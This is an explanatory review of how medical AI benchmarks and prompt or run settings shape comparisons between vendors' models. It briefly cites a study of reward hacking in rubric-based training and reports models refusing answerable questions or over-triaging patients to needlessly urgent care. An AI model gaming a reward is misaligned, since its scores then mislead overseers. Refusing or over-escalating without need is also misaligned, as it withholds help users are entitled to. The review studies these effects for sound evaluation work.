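To measure what medical training adds, researchers have to compare a model with the same model before that training. Early in the debate, they rarely made this comparison. Google built its Med-PaLM models by fine-tuning general models, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples, here medical ones. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* cites Med-PaLM 2 as evidence that training on biomedical text matters more than model size.

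According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a set of prompting techniques called Medprompt could match or beat specialised medical training on standard tests. Medprompt gave a general model worked examples similar to each question, had it write out its own reasoning, and combined its answers over several shuffled orders of the options. However, the medically trained Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4, the model used with Medprompt, came from different companies, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of medical training from other differences between the models.

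Comparisons between models that share a base model favor medical training. *Medmarks* found that recent medical models almost always outperformed their general counterparts. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests than Gemma 3 models of the same size.

Training with rubric rewards can have a large effect on a model's scores on open-ended questions. The model writes answers, a grader scores them against a rubric, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) used about 2,000 training examples to raise the HealthBench Hard score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, from 7.0 to 27.5. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) replaced human-written rubrics for each question with a reusable set of general criteria, and the resulting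 models performed about as well as models trained on the human-written rubrics.

Such a gain need not mean that the model learned more medicine. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) used HealthBench's kind of scoring as the training signal, so training and testing rewarded the same things. A model may also reward hack, which means raising its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this in a small medical model, and its main findings held on HealthBench in a milder form.

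### The leader depends on the test

The *Nature Medicine* comparison by Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues covered three general models and two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The sample sizes and scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
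|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 500 exam-style questions | 94.2 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| HealthBench, 500 items | 88.0 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |

*Medmarks* found the same reversal with other tests and an earlier Gemini model. On the 19 tests with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and GPT-5.2 fifth. On the open-ended tests, GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini eighth of 12. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular sample of questions.

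The cause of GPT's lead on HealthBench is unknown and can't be determined from the scores alone. HealthBench rewards different behavior from an exam, such as responding well to emergencies and asking for missing context. Models still did both unreliably in 2025, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Some criteria carry negative points, so a reply can lose marks for what it includes. GPT may be better at this kind of conversation. However, OpenAI created HealthBench, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and its models may be more familiar with the questions or with the style of answer that the rubrics reward.

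### When a pass requires more than the diagnosis

MedQA and HealthBench both give the model its information in writing. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) required 31 models to gather it themselves. In each of 333 tasks, a model questions a simulated patient played by another language model, orders tests through software tools, and records a diagnosis, normally within 32 turns. For a strict pass, the model must reach the correct diagnosis, make every tool call that the case's clinician author listed as required, get the details right on certain actions, and ask about every "must-ask" topic.

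Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict pass rate, at 29.4% (98 of 333 cases). It named the right disease in 302 cases (90.7%), but in 204 of those it missed a question or an action on the author's list.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required tools used | Must-ask topics covered | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 27.9% | 85.5% | 16.8% |
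| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.2% | 48.7% | 84.7% | 23.4% |

The tools column gives the share of cases in which the model made every required call, while the must-ask column gives the average share of required topics the model asked about in each case. A model that missed one of four topics in 40% of cases and none in the rest would still average 90%, but it would fail all of the cases with a missed topic. All three Google entries among the 31 models are from the lighter Flash line, so the table can't show how Google's best model would do.

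The ranking also depends on the criterion. Claude Opus 4.8 beats Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by 12 points on diagnosis but trails it by almost seven on strict passes. Either ranking could be right, depending on whether the claim is about reaching a diagnosis or carrying out a full assessment.

Strict passes are an imperfect measure of clinical thoroughness, though, because the software checks whether the name of each required tool appears in the log, not whether the result was useful. A model that omits a listed test fails whether it rejected the test as unnecessary or overlooked it. Fang and colleagues report scores only for models, so it is unclear how often a practising doctor would pass.

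The turn limit also matters, because tool calls count towards it. On 50 of the tasks, Grok 4.7 passed 22% under the default limit and 50% with 45 steps, which moved it from third of five models to first. With no limit, it passed 30%. Some of that variation is probably chance, because Claude Opus 5 passed 34% and 24% in two checks at default settings, each on 50 tasks.

Two models with similar accuracy on complete records differed widely when they had to question the patient. When Fang and colleagues supplied the full intake record at once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed 63.9% of cases correctly and GPT-5.4 about 67%. When the models had to question the patient, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 80.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell to 29.4%, widening the gap from about three percentage points to 51.

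Fang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models. On 50 tasks held back from training, its rate of correct diagnosis rose from 26% to 39%, and its rate of using all the required tools rose from 3% to 33%. Most of the held-back cases involved diseases absent from the training cases, so the model had mainly learned how to run this kind of consultation. A vendor that trains its models on similar tasks could see similar gains.

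### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data, or that the model can look them up during the test. It raises scores, but it can either widen or narrow a gap. Suppose that a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and always gets those right, and that it answers the rest with its true accuracy *c*. Its score is then

$$m + (1 - m)\,c$$

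If two models have true accuracies of 80% and 70% and both have memorised half of the test, they score 90% and 85%, and the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to five. If only the weaker model has memorised half, it scores 85% against the stronger model's 80% and appears better.

The main dispute over the *Nature Medicine* study was about contamination. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), peer reviewers objected that general models train on the answers to public test questions. The researchers responded by adding 100 real queries from physicians. Twelve clinicians reviewed the replies blind, three per reply, and again preferred the general models to the clinical products.

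OpenEvidence called for a retraction, citing contaminated data and an undisclosed conflict of interest, which the researchers deny. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. The objection about contamination is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench, which are public, but much weaker for the 100 new queries. Contamination also does little to explain why Gemini, GPT and Claude differ from one another, since all three vendors could have trained on the public sets.

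Models can also score highly without contamination. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, using 12 combinations of model, reasoning effort and prompt. All the models came out before the exams, so they can't have trained on the exam papers, but the best combination scored 94.8%.

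All 12 combinations correctly answered 668 of the 828 questions for which the researchers could compare models with human candidates. Only the other 160 questions could show differences between the models.

Saturation usually hides gaps between models. Scores of 97.4% and 94.2% look close, but the second model makes more than twice as many errors. Saturation can also create gaps, because the few remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions, mistakes in the answer key or answers in the wrong format. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model with perfect knowledge scores 97%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%.

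### Correct answers by shortcuts

A model can also choose the right option without doing the medical reasoning that the question is meant to test. The preprint *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested for this by removing the images from 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that need them. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

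Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1%. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it declined to choose when the image was missing. Declining was the more sensible response, but it lowered the model's raw accuracy.

Other changes help show where the extra points came from. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's score without images fell to 32.0% and Gemini's to 33.1%. When they replaced all four wrong options with other plausible wrong answers, the scores fell to 20.0% and 17.1%, about the level of guessing. The right answer was still on the list, so a model that had memorised it could have chosen it. This suggests that the models were getting clues from the original options.

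With the images restored, GPT-5 scored 66.3% and Gemini 67.4%, so the models did use the images. But swapping an image for one that supported a different option cut GPT-5's accuracy from 83% to 52% and Gemini's from 81% to 48%. The researchers think this suggests that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting the images reliably.

Shortcuts, such as answering an image question without the image, can distort a comparison between vendors. On 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than two points when both saw the images and by eight when neither did. Clinicians who reviewed the test sets judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be solved from the text alone. A study that used these questions to compare how well models read medical images would mostly measure other abilities.

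### Choosing cases and checking the key

Researchers should choose cases that match the intended patients. For Kenyan clinics, that means cases that reflect the diseases, drugs and guidelines found there, such as the locally written vignettes of Mwaniki and colleagues. A translated American exam is a poor substitute. In *HealMed*, accuracy changed by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu after two medical experts checked and corrected each machine-translated item, rising on some test sets and falling on others. A study should also fix the guideline and its date for each case, and state the country in the question if the answer depends on it.

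Researchers should use cases that clinicians wrote after the training cut-off of every model in the comparison, or at least never put online. They should also use accounts whose terms bar the vendor from training on what they send.

When test cases are kept secret, nobody else can check the result. Oermann's team published its rubric and some sample questions but not all 100 queries, and UpToDate criticised the sample as non-reproducible. Researchers could deposit the full set with the journal or an independent group and publish it once the study is over, but after that the cases are no longer safe for testing newer models. Fang and colleagues released all 333 KlinikeBench tasks and 13,962 recorded consultations, which lets others repeat their work but may put the material into future training data.

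The cases need to be at a difficulty that suits the models. Difficulty for people is a weak guide to difficulty for models, since in the Spanish study the correlation between how often people and models got a question right was only 0.40. A test can also be too hard to separate models well. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, *Medmarks* found that its largest open models averaged about 29% and its smallest about 15%. On an easier set about medical codes, the same groups scored 95% and 41%.

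Researchers can run a pilot and then drop most of the questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. The pilot should use models from several vendors that are not in the final comparison, because keeping the cases that one vendor's model failed would bias the comparison against that vendor. If the claim concerns safety, some easy emergencies should stay in the set. These may not separate the models, but missing even one matters more than making several errors on rare diseases.

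Several clinicians should then answer each case independently, before they see the proposed key. Where they disagree, they can accept more than one answer, rewrite the case or drop it. KlinikeBench lists accepted alternative diagnoses for this reason. Agreement is worth reporting because it varies with the question. Groups of three clinicians rated test sets for *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.90 on whether the text alone was enough and 0.67 on how closely a reader had to study the image.

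*Medmarks* notes that some new models can correct poor reference answers, so a strong model can lose points because the answer key is wrong. After the models have answered, clinicians should review every case in which most models disagree with the key, without knowing which model gave which answer. If they review only the cases that one vendor's model got wrong, every correction will help that vendor.

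## Prompts and run settings: the same for all, or the best for each

Giving every model the same prompt can favor one model over another. In a Stanford test of medical calculations, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points under a standard prompt but fell slightly behind when each model got its best prompt. Run settings, such as how long a model may reason before it answers, can also change a ranking.

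### Why one prompt can favor one model

A clinical prompt contains a case and an instruction, and may also include a role ("You are a doctor"), a few worked examples or a request to reason step by step. Models respond differently to each of these, partly because their post-training differed.

Vendors' advice on wording differs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. Unless the prompt rules out questions, a tester may get one back instead of a diagnosis. Google advises users to keep Gemini 3 prompts concise and direct, according to Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide*. A long prompt refined on another vendor's model goes against that advice.

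Small changes in prompt wording affect the strongest recent models less. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models with reworded prompts and measured how well each model's answers agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On a task that included patient histories, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947. Weaker open models often changed their answers when the wording changed.

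Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, found that adding worked examples to the prompt cut MedGemma's accuracy by 11.9% and made the model more likely to choose an option because of its position in the list. Asking the model to reason step by step cut accuracy by 5.7%. A shared prompt that did both could therefore understate what MedGemma knows.

Telling a model to act as a clinician can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the cases. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the instructions for five medical models, telling each that it was, for example, an emergency physician or nurse. Accuracy rose by up to about 20 points on 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but fell by about 10 points on 201 routine cases. The role may push models towards urgent advice, which is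 right more often for suspected strokes than for everyday complaints. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that expert roles do not reliably raise accuracy on general academic questions, so leaving the role out of a comparison should matter little.

### Six models, seven tests and five prompts

The largest measured effects come from asking a model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) gave seven tests to six models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and the small open model Qwen3 4B. Three tests covered general reasoning, science and arithmetic. The other four were medical: MedCalc-Bench (calculations from patient notes), Medec (finding errors in clinical text), and HeadQA and MedBullets (exam-style questions).

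The baseline was the standard prompt from HELM, Stanford's public benchmark suite. This prompt gives an instruction but no examples, and it doesn't ask for reasoning. The second method put the same instruction into a different template, and the third added a request to reason step by step. The last two methods used software to tune the prompt for each model. One searched for up to three good worked examples, and the other also rewrote the instruction.

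Using each model's best prompt instead of the standard one raised accuracy by about six percentage points on average and changed the rankings on five of the seven tests. The gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. Most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over models and tests, accuracy was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 61.4% with the new template, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with tuning added.

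MedCalc-Bench and HeadQA show how much the effect depends on the task:

| Accuracy (%) | MedCalc-Bench, standard | MedCalc-Bench, step by step | MedCalc-Bench, best | HeadQA, standard | HeadQA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 34.0 | 34.2 | 34.7 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 18.8 | 26.6 | 27.0 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
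| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.7 | 20.8 | 22.7 | 76.7 | 82.5 |

On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini's lead of 13.0 points over Claude became a deficit of 0.6. To see why, consider a typical calculation of this kind, a man's creatinine clearance, which estimates kidney function:

$$\frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg}}{72 \times \text{serum creatinine in mg/dL}}$$

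For a man of 70 who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the estimated creatinine clearance is 50 mL per minute. To calculate it, the model has to find three numbers in the note, recall the formula and do the arithmetic. Chat models write a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. Writing out the steps therefore gives the model intermediate results to build on, which it doesn't have if it gives the answer at once.

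o3 Mini is a reasoning model and works through such steps before every answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, so asking added only 0.2 points. Aali and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a non-reasoning model, and the same request added 14.3 points. With the standard prompt, they were therefore comparing a model that worked through the calculation with one that mostly did not.

A controlled test supports this explanation. When Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and examples the same and varied only the request for reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on MedCalc-Bench rose from 19.9% to 26.8% and Qwen3 4B's from 8.7% to 21.7%.

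Two shared prompts gave opposite rankings without any tuning. When both models got the same step-by-step prompt, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.2%. That lead is well within the margin of error of about three points on each score, so the models are best called tied.

HeadQA scores barely change because the questions mostly test recall, and five of the six models already scored above 85%. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, found that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with maths and logic. Qwen3 4B, which had the most room to improve, was the only model to gain more than two points on HeadQA.

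Even on HeadQA, the choice of shared prompt changed which model scored higher. Moving the standard instruction unchanged into the new template cut GPT-4o's score from 90.6% to 86.4% and raised Gemini's from 88.0% to 88.5%, so GPT-4o went from 2.6 points ahead to 2.1 points behind.

The "best prompt" scores are slightly too high. The tuning software did not use the test questions, but the reported best is the highest of five scores on those questions, so it includes some luck. If five prompts each had a true score of 34% and independent errors, the highest of their scores on 1,000 questions would average about 1.7 points too high. The real bias is smaller because all five prompts were tested on the same questions, so their errors were not independent. This bias could explain o3 Mini's gain of 0.7 points but not Claude's gain of 14.3. Aali and colleagues also ran each test only once and capped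 replies at under 200 tokens, which may have cut some written reasoning short.

### The same technique can help one task and hurt another

The Stanford study found few losses from better prompts, but a smaller clinical study, Chai and Zomorrodi's *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025), found large ones. It tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 cases from the MSD Manual. Each case had up to five tasks: differential diagnosis, essential immediate steps, choice of tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Each model answered three times at its default temperature and three times at zero.

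With a plain prompt, the models scored nearly 97% or more on the final diagnosis but at most 51% on choosing tests. Chai and Zomorrodi then applied Medprompt, a set of prompting techniques previously used with GPT-4, to the four tasks with room for improvement. The table shows results for the version that picks the worked examples most similar to the question.

| Accuracy (%), plain prompt → Medprompt | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
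|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 68.6 → 59.2 | 62.3 → 47.6 | 69.9 → 69.0 |
| Immediate steps | 61.8 → 58.9 | 75.3 → 74.3 | 62.2 → 74.1 |
| Choice of tests | 24.8 → 36.9 | 46.5 → 71.5 | 39.1 → 41.8 |
| Treatment | 71.0 → 50.2 | 67.6 → 67.6 | 72.8 → 69.5 |

On treatment, ChatGPT scored 3.4 points higher than Gemini with the plain prompt but 17.4 points lower with Medprompt. On the choice of tests, Medprompt improved both models' scores but widened Gemini's lead from 22 points to 35. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that imposing a structure can interfere with a model's own way of solving a problem. Random examples sometimes worked better than similar ones. They raised Llama's score on the choice of tests to 62.7%, compared with 41.8% for similar examples.

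The study's design makes these numbers hard to trust. Chai and Zomorrodi drew the worked examples from cases that each model had solved by reasoning step by step, and put the cases it had got wrong in the test set. This makes the test set harder, especially for Medprompt, which relies on the same step-by-step reasoning. Because the split depended on each model's answers, the three models may also have faced different test cases.

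The test sets were also very small. Only 12 cases covered immediate steps and 21 covered the choice of tests, and about 30% of those went into the example pool. The score was the share of correct options that a model selected, apparently with no penalty for wrong ones, so a prompt that led a model to select more options would look like an improvement. The study is good evidence that a prompt's effect can vary by model and task, but weak evidence for the size of any one change.

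### Irrelevant details in the case

The case text is also part of the prompt. Subedi (2025), in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o through their public chat apps. For some cases, Subedi wrote a second version that added details that should not matter, such as a collection of vintage teacups or pain "like stepping on a Lego barefoot", without changing the clinical findings. Gemini changed its diagnosis in 40% of these cases and ChatGPT in 30%.

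Gemini changed its diagnosis in four of the ten cases and ChatGPT in three. With so few cases, a difference of one can't show that either model is easier to distract, especially since each version ran only once.

The changes in diagnosis are probably not just random variation. In a separate test, Subedi gave each model 52 cases in four rewordings, three times each, and the diagnosis stayed the same across the repeats. But the measure counts any change of diagnosis, whether or not the original answer was right. The prompt also told the models to give only a final diagnosis, and Subedi did not test whether written reasoning would have made them more robust.

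### Temperature

Temperature controls how much chance enters a reply. At each step, a model gives every possible next token *i* a score $z_i$ and picks one with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. If one token scores one point more than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Near zero, the model almost always picks the top token.

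Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make results repeatable, as Aali and colleagues did. Chai and Zomorrodi found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between zero and the default, but they tested 12 to 36 cases per task and could have missed a moderate difference.

Many current models can no longer be run at a temperature of zero. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0 or no value, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom value without returning an error, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, so a paper could report a temperature of zero that never took effect. For Gemini 3, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that values below 1.0 may cause looping or worse reasoning. A comparison of recent flagship models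 should leave temperature at each vendor's default and use repeated runs to measure the variation.

### Reasoning effort

Many models now reason before they answer without being prompted to. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and made responses take 20–80% longer. The choice that gave o3 Mini its lead in the Stanford test is now mostly made outside the prompt, in a setting that controls how much a model reasons, usually called reasoning effort or thinking level.

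Default reasoning effort differs even within one vendor. GPT-5.4 does no reasoning by default and GPT-5.5 uses medium effort, according to *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Gemini 3.8 Flash defaults to medium, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*. A researcher who sends GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the same prompt at default settings therefore compares a model that doesn't reason with one that does.

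*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort raised its accuracy on a logic test by 20.6 points. But in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% at low and medium effort and 26% at high on 50 cases, while the average wait rose from 10 seconds to 66. Extra reasoning seems to help little when the hard part is reading the image.

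The reasoning effort setting can also reverse a ranking between vendors. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured how well models' scores agreed with reference scores on a non-clinical task. GPT-5.4 Mini beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.756 to 0.713 at the lowest setting but trailed it by 0.752 to 0.782 at medium.

Each vendor defines its own reasoning effort levels, so "medium" does not mean the same amount of reasoning across vendors. Researchers who match the labels should also report the reasoning tokens, cost and time per case.

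### Token limits, hidden instructions and repeated runs

A token limit caps the length of a reply, and on some models hidden reasoning counts towards it. Anthropic warns that when the limit is small, Claude Fable 5.2 can stop after reasoning and before writing any visible text. Asking for a direct answer in the prompt usually prevents this on Fable 5.1, but it doesn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. The same script could get an answer from the older model and an empty reply from the newer one, which a scorer would count as an error.

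At the hardest level of the logic test, GPT-5.4 at high effort used more than 15,000 reasoning tokens per question on average. The token limit should therefore be far above the longest reply in a pilot. Researchers should save the stop reason the API returns with each reply, and rerun any reply that hit the limit with a higher one.

Chat apps add settings that a tester can't see, including the vendor's system prompt. OpenAI offers API users the identifier chat-latest, which points to the latest model in ChatGPT for paying users. OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026 and recommends the GPT-6 models for production use instead. Using chat-latest brings a study closer to ChatGPT's model but doesn't reproduce the rest of the app, and the model can change during the study. Researchers who test the apps directly should use a fresh account without saved memories or personal instructions, start a new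 chat for each case, and record the date.

Repeated runs show how often a model gives a different answer to the same question. If a model diagnoses a case correctly 60% of the time, a single run records only a success or a failure. Three to five runs per case reveal much of this variation. Repeating runs doesn't show how the model would do on other patients, so it can't make up for a small set of cases.

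### Shared or tuned

The main argument for a shared prompt is that it isolates the model. If each vendor's model has its own prompt, the score also reflects the skill and time of whoever wrote it. HELM uses plain, generic prompts on the view that models should work without special phrasing for each one. Clinicians and patients also rarely tune their prompts.

Unequal tuning can also distort a ranking when no one intends to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, and found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the leaderboard.

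The case for tuning is that a hospital would adapt the prompt to whichever model it bought. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tuned the instructions for five models on eight non-clinical datasets. The rankings before and after tuning had an average correlation of 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. The best score on every dataset came from a tuned prompt, though some models scored worse after tuning.

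That result may overstate the problem. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the tuning to see how much it varied, left out reasoning models, and kept the models anonymous, which makes the results hard to reproduce. GPT-4o guided the tuning for all five models, which may have biased the prompts toward its own model family.

Prompts mattered less in *MÖVE* (2026), a test of 15 models on German public-sector tasks. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's score by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Strong models still ranked above weak ones, but those in the middle changed places with each other.

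The two findings are compatible. Changing the prompt rarely makes a weak model outscore a much stronger one, but it can easily change the ranking of models with similar scores, as flagship models from rival vendors often have. A shared prompt therefore suits a controlled comparison, while prompts tuned to each model suit a comparison of the models at their best.

### A design that reports both

A study can report both results if it fixes the procedure before testing. For example, researchers with 300 cases could set aside 100 at random for tuning and keep 200 for the test, with the same split for every model. Nobody should look at a model's answers before the split is made, or the test set may end up harder for one model than another, as in the 36-case study.

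For the shared condition, clinicians write about five versions of the instruction that mean the same thing. The versions assign no role, include no worked examples, and leave the model room to reason. Nobody adjusts them on the models being compared. The study reports each model's average, lowest, and highest score over the five versions. If the top model changes from one version to the next, the study has not found a clear leader. The case text stays the same, and any test of how irrelevant details affect the models is a separate experiment.

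For the tuned condition, every model gets the same tuning cases, the same number of attempted prompts and the same amount of human time. Each vendor's prompting guide is a reasonable starting point. If software does the tuning, the model that proposes the prompts should come from a company outside the comparison. The researchers try prompts on 60 of the tuning cases, then use the other 40 to choose among those prompts and the shared ones. They freeze the winner and run it on the 200 test cases. If it does worse than the shared prompts, they report that too, because picking the better result afterwards would repeat the bias in the Stanford study's "best" scores.

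Both conditions use each model's default reasoning effort and its highest, with generous token limits. With four models, 200 cases, five shared prompts, two effort settings and three runs each, the shared condition requires 24,000 replies. Running each prompt once cuts that to 8,000, but then differences between prompts also include chance variation between runs. A small difference is still reassuring, but explaining a large one requires repeated runs.

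The study should publish every prompt in full, including those that scored worse. Readers can then check whether a gap like o3 Mini's 13-point lead over Claude appears only when one of the models has to answer without working through the problem.

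## Refusals and safety safeguards

A question that a model refuses usually counts as wrong, even if the model knows the answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which Fable 5 got 79.7% of the MedQA exam questions right, the lowest score of four models. In the same set of replies, it was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, the highest score of the four.

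Safeguards can change a score in three ways. A model may decline a question because its post-training taught it to, as Gemini did 14 times in the Mayo Clinic's plastic surgery study. A safety classifier may block the request, so the tester gets no answer even if the model would have given one. Safety tuning may also change the answer without causing a refusal, for example by making the model hedge between several courses of action or recommend more urgent care than the patient needs.

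A question the model declined and one a safety classifier blocked can look the same in a results file. The difference matters because a vendor can retune the classifier without changing the model. An answer that safeguards have altered is harder to spot than either, because the scorer records it as an ordinary right or wrong answer.

### Most models rarely decline

Most recent models rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* collected 3,600 open-ended answers from each of four models, 400 in each of nine languages. GPT-4o declined 16 questions (0.44%), 14 of them in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. No model declined a question in English, so an English-only test would have found no difference in refusal rates.

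Refusals this rare can't explain a gap of several points. But the analysis counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined and gave no substantive information, so a reply that hedged from start to finish would count as an answer. The analysis also left out Anthropic's models, which have the best-documented classifiers.

### Cautious answers without a refusal

The clearest figures on cautious answers come from *Diagnosis and Triage Performance of Contemporary Large Language Models on Short Clinical Vignettes* by Xu, Zhao and Huang (2025). In March 2025 they tested eight systems, including ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, on 48 vignettes of fewer than 50 words each. The correct answers were split evenly among four levels of urgency: emergency, within a day, within a week, and self-care.

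In *LLMs near physician diagnosis but lag in triage*, each system answered the cases twice. The first prompt only told it to act as a senior doctor. The second, a structured prompt, also showed it the other 47 vignettes with their correct answers. The averages below come from a summary of the paper, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*.

| Average of eight systems (%) | Role only | With 47 solved cases |
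|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 89.84 | 91.67 |
| Correct urgency | 76.82 | 86.20 |
| Safety of advice | 89.06 | 94.53 |
| Over-triage | 53.15 | 65.62 |

"Safety of advice" is the share of all answers that were at least as urgent as the reference answer. "Over-triage" is the share of wrong answers that were too urgent. According to both summaries, the structured prompt made the advice safer but sent more patients to unnecessarily urgent care.

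The averages don't support that trade-off. The safety figure counts answers at least as urgent as the reference, so subtracting accuracy from safety in the third column gives the share of all answers that were too urgent. With the structured prompt, that share fell from 12.2% to 8.3%, while the share that was not urgent enough fell from 10.9% to 5.5%. The solved cases halved under-triage, the dangerous kind of error, but cut over-triage by only a third, so over-triage made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

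The structured prompt also gives a system help that few real users could provide. It includes 47 solved cases, and because there are 12 cases at each level of urgency, a system could in principle find the missing answer by checking which level has only 11.

Xu and colleagues tested only finished products, not the same model before and after safety tuning, so none of this shows that safety tuning caused the excess urgency. Okonkwo and colleagues cite a 2023 study that compared OpenAI's GPT-4 before and after safety tuning and found that its accuracy on medical exams fell by three to five points.

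Newer studies suggest that models differ in the direction of their errors. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. The paper suggests that developers optimise models to be helpful and harmless in general, without weighing clinical trade-offs, but it did not test this. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) found errors in both directions. GPT-5.5 tended to overrate urgency, with an over-triage rate of 39.4%, while Gemini Pro tended to underrate it, with an under-triage rate of 42.8%. ChatGPT Health, which underrated more than half of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai study, also overrated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

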